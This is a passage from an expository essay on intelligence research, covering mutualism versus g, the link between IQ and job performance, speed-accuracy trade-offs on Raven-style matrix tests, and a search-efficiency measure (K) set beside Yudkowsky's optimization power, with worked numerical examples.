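Here a sets the pace of growth, L is the level vocabulary would reach by itself, and m is how strongly reasoning helps it. A matching equation describes the growth of reasoning. Vocabulary stops growing when the part in brackets reaches zero, that is, when x = L + m × y.

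Suppose m is 0.2 in both directions. A child with a limit of 10 for each ability ends up at 12.5 on both. A second child has the same limit for reasoning but a limit of 14 for vocabulary, and ends up at 13.3 in reasoning and 16.7 in vocabulary. The second child reasons better only because of a higher limit for vocabulary. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount across many children, the final abilities will correlate at 2m ÷ (1 + m²), or about 0.38. That is within the usual range for pairs of mental tests, even though the model contains no general ability. With many abilities, van der Maas and colleagues found that the correlations can persist even when the links are weak and sparse and a few are harmful.

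Mutualism has an advantage over Thomson's theory because it predicts growth that researchers can look for. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more on matrix problems, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a model based on g. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. They also used simulations to check that a study of this size could have favoured the rival models if those had been correct.

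This is good evidence that vocabulary and reasoning grow together as the theory predicts, but not yet that such growth accounts for all of g. Neither study changed anyone's vocabulary to see whether their reasoning changed too, so something else, such as better teaching, might have improved both. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has also objected that g looks stable from age three, whereas mutualism should make correlations between abilities weaker in young children. Van der Maas and Kan replied that Gignac's main premise was wrong.

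In both alternatives, g is more like an economic index, which summarizes how companies are doing, than a temperature, which causes the readings on thermometers. If g is a summary, there may be no single thing for mental speed to explain. Speed could be one of Thomson's bonds that many tests draw on, or one of several abilities that help each other grow.

### What a total score hides

In *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, Sternberg (2022) objects that factors don't show how people solve a problem from beginning to end. To solve the analogy "dark is to light as tall is to what?", a person has to understand the words, see that dark and light are opposites, and apply the same relation to tall. With rarer words, one person might fail because they didn't know them and another because they missed the relation, and both would get the same score. Sternberg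 notes that a supposed test of verbal reasoning can turn out to be mostly a vocabulary test. Raven's matrices avoid words, but a correct answer still doesn't show whether someone built the missing figure or eliminated the other options.

Sternberg is just as critical of attempts to find the basic process behind intelligence through correlations, including those with reaction time. So many measures correlate with IQ that a correlation can't single out one of them as fundamental. He also finds it ironic that researchers who turned to mental processes to get beyond IQ tests then judged each process by how well it correlated with IQ. A study that traces every step of a solution would avoid judging processes this way, but it would still have to establish which differences between solvers matter.

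### What the scores predict

Defenders of IQ reply that the scores are useful whatever g turns out to be. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in intelligence tests and predicts school achievement, income, health and longevity, among other things. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, about half of the variation in scores is stable from age 11 to about 80. A test that measured only skill at puzzles would be unlikely to produce these results. But they can't show what g is, because a good summary of many abilities could predict just as much as a single ability.

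Defenders of IQ have most often cited its correlation with job performance. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* recounts that hundreds of studies before the 1970s found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that these were too low for two reasons. Supervisors' ratings of performance are unreliable, and workers who already have a job vary less in ability than applicants, which weakens the correlation as it did for Wissler's Columbia students. Corrections for both problems raised the estimate to 0.51 by 1998.

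Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, cut this to 0.31. They accept the formula for the second correction but say that researchers misapplied it. Researchers estimated how much hiring narrows the range of test scores from studies in which employers had used the test to choose people, then applied that estimate to all studies. But about 80 percent of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen in other ways, so hiring would have narrowed the range much less.

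Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reject the revision. They argue that dismissals, promotions and people's own choice of jobs also narrow the range of scores among existing employees, and that the manual for the main American test used in these studies contains the data to prove it. Hunter had estimated from these data that scores varied about 50 percent more among applicants than among employees. In *A reply to commentaries* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues report that a newer set of studies of the same test, with about 38,000 people, puts the difference at only 6 percent. The simplest standard correction raises a correlation of 0.31 to about 0.44 with Hunter's figure and to about 0.33 with the newer one.

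Recent studies have found still weaker correlations. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 percent (0.22 squared) of the variation in performance, compared with 26 percent for the old estimate of 0.51. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, also find a steep decline over time. They argue that as employers came to require degrees, applicants for the same job became more alike in ability, which lowered the correlation. If they are right, the decline doesn't mean that ability has become less useful at work.

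Most of these estimates also depend on supervisors' opinions. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Jeffrey Cucina and Theodore Hayes cite a large US Army project in which general mental ability correlated at 0.65 with soldiers' general proficiency but at only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, after correction for the narrower range of ability among soldiers. Sackett and colleagues agree that their lower estimate applies only to supervisors' ratings, and that ability is probably still important for predicting how well people learn in training and handle the technical parts of a job.

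## Whether faster solvers reason better

We can't tell from the usefulness of IQ scores whether people who solve problems faster also reason better. Comparing people's times isn't enough either, because almost anyone can answer sooner by accepting more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off.

Suppose Ana has a 30 percent chance of solving a hard item in each half minute she works on it, and Carla has a 20 percent chance. Ana gives up after half a minute, so she solves 30 percent of such items. Carla keeps going for two minutes and solves 59 percent (1 − 0.8⁴). Carla gets the higher score, although Ana would have solved 76 percent if she had also worked for two minutes. Scores and response times therefore reflect when people choose to stop as well as how well they reason.

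### A time limit that almost nobody needed

One way to separate speed from reasoning is to vary the time limit. Gonthier followed his review of time limits with an experiment on 295 French students, who did 18 of the 36 items in Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. He randomly assigned them to have no limit, 20 minutes or 10 minutes. Nearly everyone can finish these items in 20 minutes, and testers usually allow the same pace for the full test. Students with a limit saw an on-screen countdown, which paused after each item while they rated their confidence and described how they had solved it.

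| Time limit | Average time taken | Items solved (of 18) | Items not reached | Average confidence | Correlation of score with time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 minutes | 10.5 | none | 63% | 0.51 |
| 20 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 9.2 | 0.22% | 56% | 0.45 |
| 10 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 8.5 | 2.24% | 52% | 0.24 |

Even the 20-minute limit lowered scores (d = 0.35, or about 5 IQ points). Running out of time can't explain this, because the 99 students in that group failed to reach only four of their combined 1,782 items, and one student accounted for three of those.

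When they had a 20-minute limit, the students hurried from the start. They spent about 21 seconds on the first item, compared with 30 seconds when they had no limit. Saving time early was reasonable because they didn't know how hard the later items would be, but on average they finished with half their time left. Gonthier suggests telling people beforehand that the limit is long enough for almost everyone, though he did not test whether this helps.

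Gonthier found that students' answers were less accurate with a time limit than without one, even when the answers compared took equally long. This suggests that the students didn't make more mistakes only because they had less time to think. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a student who takes 40 seconds under a limit might have taken 50 without one, and so may have found the item harder than a student who took 40 seconds without a limit. But in the untimed group, slower answers were not reliably less accurate than faster ones, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

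The time limit therefore seems to have changed how the students reasoned. They were less confident, and those with 10 minutes reported relying less on working out the missing figure first. Gonthier thinks they may have taken in less of the grid, checked their answers less or guessed more. He did not measure anxiety, which could also have contributed.

The limit did not clearly help or harm one kind of student more than another. Scores correlated with working memory at 0.32 without a limit, 0.34 with 20 minutes and 0.42 with 10, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. This weakly supports using time limits to rank people. With about 100 students per group, the correlation would have had to rise from 0.32 to about 0.55 to be statistically significant. Each student also took only one version of the test, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed places in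 the ranking.

### Removing the effect of the clock from a score

Time limits may also inflate the correlation between mental speed and reasoning, as critics of the speed theory have objected. In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) tried to measure this effect in 200 people aged 17 to 30. The participants took Cattell's Culture Fair Test, which has four sets of figure puzzles, each with a limit of three or four minutes. They also did a version of Hick's reaction-time task in which a signal could appear in one, two or four places.

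The method relies on the order of the puzzles, because reasoning ability should matter throughout a set, while a shortage of time should matter mainly towards the end. The model therefore treats each answer as depending on both reasoning and speededness, the effect of the time limit. Reasoning has the same weight on every puzzle, while speededness has no weight on the puzzles that everyone reached and a growing weight on those after them. If someone solves the early puzzles and then runs out of time, the model attributes much of the loss at the end to speededness rather than poor reasoning.

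Before this separation, reasoning correlated with reaction time at −0.42, so people who reacted faster tended to do better on the test. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.32, and the variation shared by the two measures fell from about 18 percent to 10 percent. The time limit had exaggerated the link between speed and reasoning, but most of the correlation remained.

Borter and colleagues also divided reaction time into two parts. A person's basic part stays the same whether the signal can appear in one, two or four places, and probably reflects things like seeing the signal, pressing the key and being alert. The complexity-related part grows with the number of places. Average reaction times rose from 263 milliseconds with one possible place to 321 with two and 402 with four.

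Reasoning had almost no correlation with basic speed (−0.07), but it correlated at −0.48 with the complexity-related part. Speededness correlated at −0.29 with basic speed and −0.02 with the complexity-related part. So seeing and pressing quickly seems to help people keep up with a time limit, while people who reason well tend to lose less time when a choice becomes harder. These results fit Roth's idea about Hick's law better than those of most earlier studies.

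In Gonthier's experiment, the time limit reduced accuracy on early items about as much as on late ones, but Borter and colleagues' model measures the effect only on late items. If some people lose more than others on the early items, the time limit will still affect the model's estimates of their reasoning. Borter and colleagues also accept that tiredness and learning can change performance towards the end of a test, so their speededness factor probably reflects more than the time limit.

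Two older studies compared timed and untimed tests directly, with conflicting results. In 1986, Vernon and Kantor gave half their participants timed intelligence tests and the other half untimed ones. Reaction time correlated slightly more strongly with the untimed tests, though the difference was not significant. In 2002, Wilhelm and Schulze gave 367 people both timed and untimed reasoning tests, and found that speed correlated more strongly with the timed ones.

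The two studies may disagree because they measured speed differently. Vernon and Kantor used reaction times, while Wilhelm and Schulze used paper tests of clerical speed. Clerical tests are also timed, so they may have more in common with a timed reasoning test than reaction times do. But Wilhelm and Schulze found that speed was related to scores on untimed reasoning tests too, so time limits alone can't explain the connection.

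### Faster on easy problems, slower on hard ones

Hick's task takes less than half a second, whereas a hard matrix problem can take minutes. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) compared performance on simple and difficult tasks in 1,176 adults aged 22 to 35 from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study. Participants with higher g were faster on two simple speed tests (g correlated with speed at 0.43 and 0.25). They were slower on a 24-item matrix test with no time limit, where g correlated at 0.50 with their median time for correct answers.

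An alternative explanation is that high scorers see more of the hard, slow items, because the items get harder and the test ends after five wrong answers in a row. If two people both take 10 seconds on every easy item and 60 seconds on every hard one, but only one of them gets past the easy items, that person will have the longer median time even though both work at the same speed.

Schirner and colleagues checked this by comparing people's times on the same item. People with higher g gave correct answers faster on the first eight items and more slowly on the other sixteen, so the stopping rule can't explain the change in direction. It could still have inflated the correlation of 0.50, which mixes times from easy and hard items. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much slower high scorers are on a given problem.

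To explain the pattern, the researchers built computer models of 650 participants' brains and connected each to a small simulated circuit that chooses between two options. When activity in different brain regions was more synchronized, the circuit took longer to gather evidence and made fewer mistakes. Synchronization could therefore be a biological basis for the speed-accuracy trade-off, but the evidence from real brains is weak. The participants' average brain connectivity correlated at only 0.13 with their time on correct answers and at 0.02 with g. Schirner and colleagues acknowledge that many other mechanisms could fit the same data.

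### Lucky guesses

Comparing times on the same item has another problem, because Schirner and colleagues looked only at correct answers. On a hard item, many of the weaker solvers who answered correctly may have guessed, which takes little time.

Lucky guesses can make weak solvers look faster than strong ones, even when the weak solvers take longer to work out an answer. Suppose a hard item has eight options, and people who can't solve it guess after 15 seconds. Of 100 strong solvers, 60 work out the answer in 60 seconds and 40 guess, 5 of them correctly. The group's correct answers, including guesses, take 56.5 seconds on average. Of 100 weak solvers, 4 work out the answer in 80 seconds and 96 guess, 12 of them correctly. Their correct answers take about 31 seconds on average, so they look almost twice as fast as the strong solvers.

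Guessing could therefore produce at least part of the reversal on hard items. A test without answer options is one way to rule out guessing. Weber, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing*, studied 198 people who had to build the missing figure from a kit of 24 symbols. Each symbol can be included or left out, so there are nearly 17 million possible answers and a lucky guess is very unlikely. The participants had up to 90 seconds for each of 22 items.

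People with middling scores took the longest, while both low and high scorers were faster. A straight line relating time to score accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in scores, while a curve accounted for 23 percent. These times included wrong answers, so the result doesn't directly repeat Schirner and colleagues' comparison, but it shows that the best solvers aren't always the slowest, even on a test where the average person solved only about 8 of the 22 items.

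Weber and colleagues used the computer's record of every click to divide people into two groups. The 111 people in the more structured group tended to finish one rule before starting the next. They solved 12.2 items on average and spent 56 seconds per item. The other 87 jumped between rules more often, solved 2.3 items on average and spent 46 seconds per item. Within the structured group, faster people scored higher.

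The correlation within the structured group comes partly from how the researchers formed the group. They sorted people by their scores and by how long they paused between rules, so someone with a fairly low score was more likely to be put in the structured group if their pauses were long. This would lower the average score of the slower people in the group. The curve for all 198 people is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the sorting.

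### Do strong solvers succeed because they spend longer?

If lucky guesses fully explained why strong solvers look slower on hard items, the difference should disappear once researchers count wrong answers too. Cheyette and Piantadosi (2024), in *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance*, tested this by giving Raven's matrices to 300 people online, with a 40-minute limit. They removed the people who clicked through fastest and analysed both right and wrong answers from the other 276. The best-scoring quarter spent about three times as long on the hard items as the lowest-scoring quarter.

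People who slowed down more as the items got harder tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.65, which accounts for 42 percent of the variation in scores, while general pace added only about 1 percent. The correlation was almost the same (0.66) when the researchers kept only the 176 people who had solved the first three items and at least a quarter of the test, so careless participants don't seem to explain the result.

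Cheyette and Piantadosi suspect that much of what the test measures is willingness to make an effort. They point to earlier experiments in which paying people for good performance raised their IQ scores by as much as 15 points. Their own participants received a fixed $7.50 however well they did, and so had little reason to struggle with a hard item. Only 4 percent ran out of time, which makes it less likely that the others skipped hard items to save time for the rest.

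To estimate what people could have done with equal time, the researchers built a model that predicts response times and accuracy together. It allows for lucky guesses on an eight-option test:

chance of a correct answer = p + (1 − p)/8

If p, the chance of getting the answer without guessing, is 0.40, the chance of a correct answer is 0.475, including lucky guesses. The model then estimates how well each person would do if everyone spent the same time and slowed down equally on hard items. These estimates correlated with actual scores at no more than 0.69, so Cheyette and Piantadosi conclude that Raven's matrices capture at most about half of the variation in ability once time is controlled.

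That conclusion depends on treating time spent as separate from ability. People have more reason to continue when they can see a way forward than when they are lost. If ability affects how long people persist, adjusting for time removes some of the ability the researchers want to measure. The model also allows for correct guesses but doesn't treat guesses as faster than other answers, so it can't fully separate guessing from a lack of persistence.

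Weber and colleagues' results also suggest that lack of effort is not the whole explanation. In their test, slowing down on hard items accounted for only 17 percent of the variation in scores. Fifteen people solved none of the 22 items, which each had at least two rules, but they solved an average of 3.6 out of four easier items with a single rule. They evidently understood the task and tried at least some of it, but failed when they had to combine rules.

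Gonthier's experiment provides the best evidence on whether extra time produces the higher scores, because it took that time away. Students spent an average of 73 seconds on the second-to-last item without a time limit, but 42 seconds when they had 10 minutes for the test. Yet accuracy fell no more on the late items than on the early ones. Gonthier suggests that spending a long time on very hard items brings diminishing returns.

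The 10-minute limit also reduced the correlation between score and time from 0.51 to 0.24, which shows that it removed much of the extra time strong solvers usually take. Students with large working memories still outscored those with small ones by at least as much as they did without a limit. Their lead should have shrunk if it had come mainly from the extra time. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but spending longer seems to be partly a result of being able to make progress, and not just a cause of success.

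In *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, von Gugelberg and Troche (2025) recorded the eye movements of 210 people working on Raven's matrices. From about item 17 onwards, better reasoners slowed down more than weaker ones, as Cheyette and Piantadosi had found. Time spent looking at the grid correlated with scores at 0.63, so strong solvers were using the extra time to study the problem. However, the 30-minute limit may have affected how long people were prepared to look.

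In Raven's test, the hard items come last, so people might slow down because of an item's position rather than its difficulty. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* (von Gugelberg, 2026) avoided this problem by using a matrix test that mixes easy and hard items. Among 300 people, better reasoners changed their behaviour more when an item was hard. They spent a larger share of their time on the grid and switched less often between the grid and the options. This supports the idea that they respond to difficulty itself, but the study analysed shares of time, so it doesn't show that they also took longer overall. It is probably not an independent replication either, since both studies describe a group of 217 people, apparently the same ones.

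### What a fast answer can show

Almost everyone solves easy problems correctly, so differences in time mostly reflect how quickly people can reach the right answer, not how much accuracy they give up for speed. People with higher g tend to be faster on these problems. The advantage is modest, and Borter and colleagues' results suggest that it comes less from basic quickness than from handling more complex choices efficiently.

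Someone who spends little time on a hard problem may have seen the solution at once, guessed or given up, while someone who spends longer may be making progress, checking an answer or stuck. An item's difficulty also depends on the person. The best solvers in Weber and colleagues' study may have been faster than the middling ones because they found many of the same items easy.

A newer statistical model allows for such differences by treating slow and fast answers to an item separately. *Conditional Dependence across Slow and Fast Item Responses* (2024) applied it to several tests, including one of verbal analogies. One analogy was generally easier for people who answered it fast, but in one group of test-takers, 57 percent of slow answers and none of the fast ones were correct. A rule that converted speed into ability for the whole sample would have misjudged this group.

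This is a problem for tests that reward speed directly, such as the parts of the Wechsler tests that give bonus points for quick answers. On easy items, the bonus rewards speed that tends to go with higher g. On hard items, it could give a lucky guesser more credit than someone who worked out the answer, and would often penalize strong solvers for taking time to study the problem.

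## Intelligence as search efficiency

A test that gives a bonus for quick answers penalizes people for every second they take on a problem. It could instead penalize each wrong turn or failed attempt. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) proposes a measure that allows for this, called search efficiency. It compares the resources a solver uses to reach a goal with those that blind search would use on the same problem.

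The proposal grew out of a dispute about whether single cells and tissues learn, remember and make decisions. Some biologists say they do, while critics object that stretching these words so far makes them meaningless. An intelligence test can't settle the dispute, because an amoeba can't take one and a test designed around human abilities would favour humans. Chis-Ciure and Levin think chance is a fairer standard because it isn't based on any species' abilities. A researcher can compare a cell, an animal or a machine with a random searcher facing the same task, and put all the results on one scale.

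Chis-Ciure and Levin take their idea of intelligence from the American psychologist William James, who described it as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. They treat intelligence as a matter of degree and measure it by search efficiency. They accept that an efficient search does not necessarily count as thought in their critics' fuller sense, which includes the ability to represent the world wrongly.

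### The five parts of a problem space

A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 possible codes, and a person tries a code by setting the dials and pulling. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a problem like this by its states, operators, constraints, evaluation and horizon. They see the first two as the main focus of Newell and Simon, and they explicitly add the other three.

The states are the 10,000 settings of the dials, including the one that opens the lock. The operators are the moves from one state to another. On the lock, a move means setting a code and pulling, and the simplest cost function counts each move as one try. It could also measure time or energy. The constraints exclude impossible moves, such as leaving a dial between two digits.

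The evaluation rates how good each state is for the solver. If the solver can only tell whether the lock is open, the 9,999 wrong codes are all equally bad. But if each dial clicks at its right digit, a code with three right digits is better than one with two. The horizon is how many steps ahead the solver considers. One step is enough on this lock, while a chess player needs more.

Search efficiency, K, is then:

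K = log₁₀(expected cost of blind search ÷ expected cost for the solver)

The expected search effort is the average over many attempts. Blind search ignores the evaluation and the horizon, so they affect K only by helping the solver choose better moves.

Blind search on the lock means picking a code at random, forgetting it and picking again. Each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so it takes 10,000 tries on average. A solver who can feel the clicks turns the first dial until it clicks, which takes between one and ten tries, or 5.5 on average. All four dials take about 22 tries. Blind search therefore takes about 455 times as many tries (10,000 ÷ 22), which makes K about 2.7.

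A K of 0 means the solver does no better than blind search. Each further unit means a tenfold reduction in effort, so a solver with a K of 3 reaches the goal with a thousandth of the effort. A solver who keeps returning to the same few wrong codes can do worse than blind search and have a negative K. One unit equals 3.32 bits, because halving the effort 3.32 times reduces it to a tenth. The solver who feels the clicks has a K of about 8.8 bits.

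K therefore has the true zero and the fixed unit that an IQ score lacks. But its unit is a ratio of search effort, and we can't infer from the arithmetic that a tenfold reduction in effort on a lock takes as much intelligence as a tenfold reduction in a maze. A K of 2 means ten times the reduction of a K of 1, not twice.

Chis-Ciure and Levin also see K as an improvement on raw reaction times because it takes account of how hard the task would be for a random searcher. Someone who opens a four-dial lock in 22 tries has a K of 2.7, while someone who needs 22 tries for a two-dial lock, with only 100 codes, has a K of 0.7. But when two people work on the same lock, a random search would be equally hard for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If one needs 22 tries and the other 44, their K values differ by 0.3 however many codes there are. Counting tries would rank them just as well, so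 K is only really needed for comparing performance on different problems.

### When savings add up

Chis-Ciure and Levin state that K also adds up over independent stages of a problem, provided that the total saving is the product of the savings at each stage.

Suppose a courier has to find one room in a district of identical buildings and can rule out a building only by searching it. A blind search covers 100 buildings on average and takes 1,000 steps in each, for a total of 100,000 steps. A good courier searches only 10 buildings and takes 10 steps in each, for a total of 100. The courier saves tenfold on the choice of buildings (K = 1) and a hundredfold inside them (K = 2). The total saving is a thousandfold, so K is 3, the sum of the two.

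If the right building has a sign, checking a building takes one step and only the right one needs searching. Blind search then takes 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 steps, and the good courier takes 10 + 10 = 20. The savings at each stage are the same as before, but the total saving is only 55-fold, and K is 1.7. Many everyday tasks consist of stages that people finish one after another, so their step counts add rather than multiply, and the K of the whole task can't be the sum of the stages' K values.

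The difference between multiplying and adding also explains most of the skilled solver's success with the lock. Without clicks, the search takes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 tries. Clicks let the solver finish one dial before starting the next, so even someone who picks digits at random and forgets which ones have failed needs only 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 tries on average. This reduction is worth 2.4 units of K. Remembering the failed digits lowers the average to 22 tries and adds less than 0.3.

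These two contributions always add up to the total, because the second is measured from the number of tries left after the first. K can therefore be used to divide the credit for a solution between strategies, which is one of the uses Chis-Ciure and Levin intend for it. But the division depends a little on the order in which the strategies are counted. Without clicks, remembering failed codes halves the 10,000 tries and contributes 0.30 to K, but once the solver can feel the clicks, memory contributes only 0.26.

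### Why speed cancels out

Suppose each try takes t seconds for both the blind searcher and the solver. Blind search then takes 10,000 × t seconds and the solver takes 22 × t. Dividing one by the other cancels t, so K is 2.7 whether a try takes a second or a minute. If Ana and Ben used the same method on the lock, they would have the same K even if Ana worked ten times as fast, so the mental speed that Jensen considered so important would not affect K.

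This works only if the blind searcher moves at the solver's pace. Suppose the skilled solver needs a minute per try to feel for the click, while a blind searcher spins the dials and pulls once a second. If the cost function counts seconds, blind search takes 10,000 seconds and the solver takes 22 × 60 = 1,320, so K falls from 2.7 to 0.9. Counting tries can instead overstate efficiency, because it leaves out thinking time. Someone who studied the lock for a week and then opened it on the first try would have a K of 4.

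A time limit can even make the guesser more likely to succeed than the skilled solver. In ten minutes, a guesser who makes one try a second gets 600 tries and has about a 6 percent chance of opening the lock. A skilled solver who makes one try a minute gets ten tries, which is enough only if the four dials together need ten or fewer. That is true of 210 of the 10,000 codes, or about 2 percent. Over many ten-minute tests, guessing would therefore work nearly three times as often as skill.

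With half an hour, the guesser's chance of opening the lock rises to 16 percent and the skilled solver's to 93 percent. The skilled solver always finishes within 40 minutes, whereas the guesser takes 2 hours and 47 minutes on average. The ten-minute result still correctly predicts who will open a lock in ten minutes, but it is a poor guide to who has the better method. K shows which method is better at any time limit, provided that the cost function counts tries.

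K is hard to apply to people who give up, because they never reach the goal and so have no cost to put into the formula. Ben, who took no wrong turns in the early mazes, abandoned the largest one. If a tester leaves that maze out, Ben will keep a higher K than Carla, who solved it.

*Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities* (2026) deals with this problem in a study of computer programs that look for chains of steps between equivalent theories in physics. It compares each program with an uninformed search, which checks everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. It then multiplies the program's saving by its success rate, so a pair of theories that the program fails to connect counts as zero. By this rule, someone with a hundredfold saving who solves nine mazes out of ten would get credit for a ninetyfold saving. On K's logarithmic scale, though, a solver who failed on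 nine problems out of ten would lose only one unit, and could regain it by being ten times as efficient on the tenth.

### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin's first worked example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls towards the source of a chemical called cyclic AMP. It moves by pushing out a pseudopod, a temporary bulge about 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long, roughly every 15 seconds.

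In their description, the states are about 500 patches on the cell's surface, and the moves are the pseudopods. The constraints include the tension in the cell's outer layer, which stops a bulge from growing too far. The evaluation is the energy the cell uses to move. The horizon is the time the chemical takes to spread across the cell, about a third of a second. This is roughly one time step in their model, so the cell hardly looks ahead.

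The cell has to travel ten times its own length, or 100 micrometres. Without a signal to follow, amoebas wander at random, and experiments that tracked single cells suggest that they spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. The time a wandering cell needs is roughly the square of the distance divided by this rate:

- at 40 square micrometres a minute, 100² ÷ 40 = 250 minutes, or 15,000 seconds
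- at 30 square micrometres a minute, 100² ÷ 30 = 333 minutes, or 20,000 seconds

In experiments that Chis-Ciure and Levin cite, a cell that follows the signal arrives in about 100 seconds. This cuts the time by a factor of 150 to 200, which gives a K of 2.2 to 2.3.

They point out that another common formula for random movement halves the blind time. This lowers K only to between 1.9 and 2.0, because halving a search time never changes K by more than 0.3. The figure of 100 seconds is more doubtful. If a cell advances 3 micrometres with each pseudopod, it needs about 33 pseudopods to travel 100 micrometres, and at one every 15 seconds the journey takes 500 seconds. K would then be only 1.5 to 1.6, making the amoeba 30 to 40 times as efficient as a wandering cell, which still supports the conclusion that it does much better than chance.

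This calculation uses very little of the five-part description. It omits the 500 patches and the energy the cell uses. It measures the search by elapsed time, so speed doesn't have to cancel out. If the signal made the cell crawl twice as fast without steering it any better, the journey would take half as long and K would rise by 0.3.

The second example is a planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. In a barium solution its head degenerates, and within 37 days it grows a new one that tolerates barium. Chis-Ciure and Levin compare this with the time it would take to try combinations of genes at random, and arrive at a K of about 21. The worm takes far longer to reach its goal than the amoeba does, so its much higher K comes entirely from the enormous amount of time they calculate for blind search.

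Chis-Ciure and Levin reasonably argue that even if living things seem obviously better than blind search, measuring the advantage lets other researchers test the result, compare it between species and prove it wrong. The amoeba example supports this, since anyone can check the 100 seconds and recalculate K. But the accuracy of K depends on the estimate of how much work blind search would take, and researchers can't observe a flatworm trying genes at random to check that estimate.

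### Earlier versions of the idea

Chis-Ciure and Levin quote Newell and Simon on averting the exponential explosion of search, and treat this as the core of their own project. Newell and Simon compared how many branches chess programs and grandmasters examined, but didn't turn such comparisons into a general score. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space, which made speed part of the definition again.

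Levin had also made a less formal version of the argument in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), where he describes intelligence as finding a way through many kinds of space, including the space of possible body shapes. In one of his examples, a fence separates a dog from its goal, and the dog has to move away from the goal for a while to get around the fence. A less capable animal would stay at the nearest point it could reach.

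The closest forerunner of K is a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He ranks all possible outcomes by how much the solver would like them, then finds the share that are at least as good as the one the solver achieved. The smaller the share, the more the solver has accomplished. Optimization power is the number of times you must halve the set of all outcomes to reach that share. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good, the solver's optimization power is about 20 bits.

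An open lock is one state in 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The score is the same whether the person felt for the clicks or guessed all night, because it depends only on the result. One of Yudkowsky's readers complained that the measure didn't account for the number of trials, but Yudkowsky didn't mean it to measure effort. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means achieving unlikely results in many different fields without using too many resources. According to a summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one should divide optimization power by the resources the solver used, or by the amount of optimization that went into making the solver.

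The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky largely agreed. He called the division "handwaving", but thought that a measure of intelligence had to account for resources somehow. Otherwise natural selection, which has had 3.85 billion years to work, would seem as intelligent as human engineers. He suggested that it might only be possible to say which of two minds does better with the same resources, without giving either a score.

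Yudkowsky's own example shows the problem with dividing bits of optimization by computer operations. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, yet he suspected that the second was much better designed. Their K values differ widely because K is based on the number of blind tries, rather than the number of bits, divided by the number of operations the solver uses. Suppose that testing one possibility takes one operation. Blind search needs 2 to the power 40 tries, or about 1.1 trillion, to match the first mind, so that mind is barely better than blind search and its K is 0.04. Matching the second takes about 1.2 trillion trillion tries, so its K is 11.8.

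When blind search draws possibilities at random and every try costs the same, a simple formula connects the two measures:

K × 3.32 = bits of optimization − log₂(number of tries the solver needed)

The skilled solver needs 22 tries, and log₂(22) is about 4.5 bits. Subtracting this from 13.3 bits leaves 8.8 bits, which is a K of 2.7. The guesser needs 10,000 tries, or 13.3 bits, so the difference is 0 bits and K is 0.

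### Easy problems with rare solutions

K shares a weakness with Yudkowsky's measure that another of his readers pointed out. Suppose one program has to write ten million ones and zeros so that no two neighbours are the same, and another has to write ten million that play as a pleasant song. Only two sequences solve the first problem, one starting with 1 and the other with 0, while a vast number solve the second. The first program therefore gets more bits of optimization, although anyone can write it in a few lines and composing a song is much harder.

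The same thing happens to K. Blind search would need about 2 to the power 9,999,999 tries to find an alternating sequence. Even if the cost function assigns the short program ten million moves, one for each digit, its K is about three million, far above the flatworm's 21, although the program only switches between two digits.

Yudkowsky replied that the problem looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. A searcher who could submit only whole sequences, and learned only whether each was right, would indeed find the alternating sequence harder than the song. He argued that how impressive a solution is depends on how hard it was to find the method that produced it. This answers the objection to his measure of results, but K still has a problem as a measure of intelligence, because it counts the insight of the person who wrote the program as the program's own.

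A similar doubt applies to the lock. If the clicks were loud enough for anyone to hear, everyone who opened it would have a K of about 2.7, and the score would reflect the lock more than the solver. K is more informative when solvers have to discover the structure of a problem for themselves. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) makes the related argument that learning in AI systems should aim at solving unseen problems efficiently rather than at imitation.

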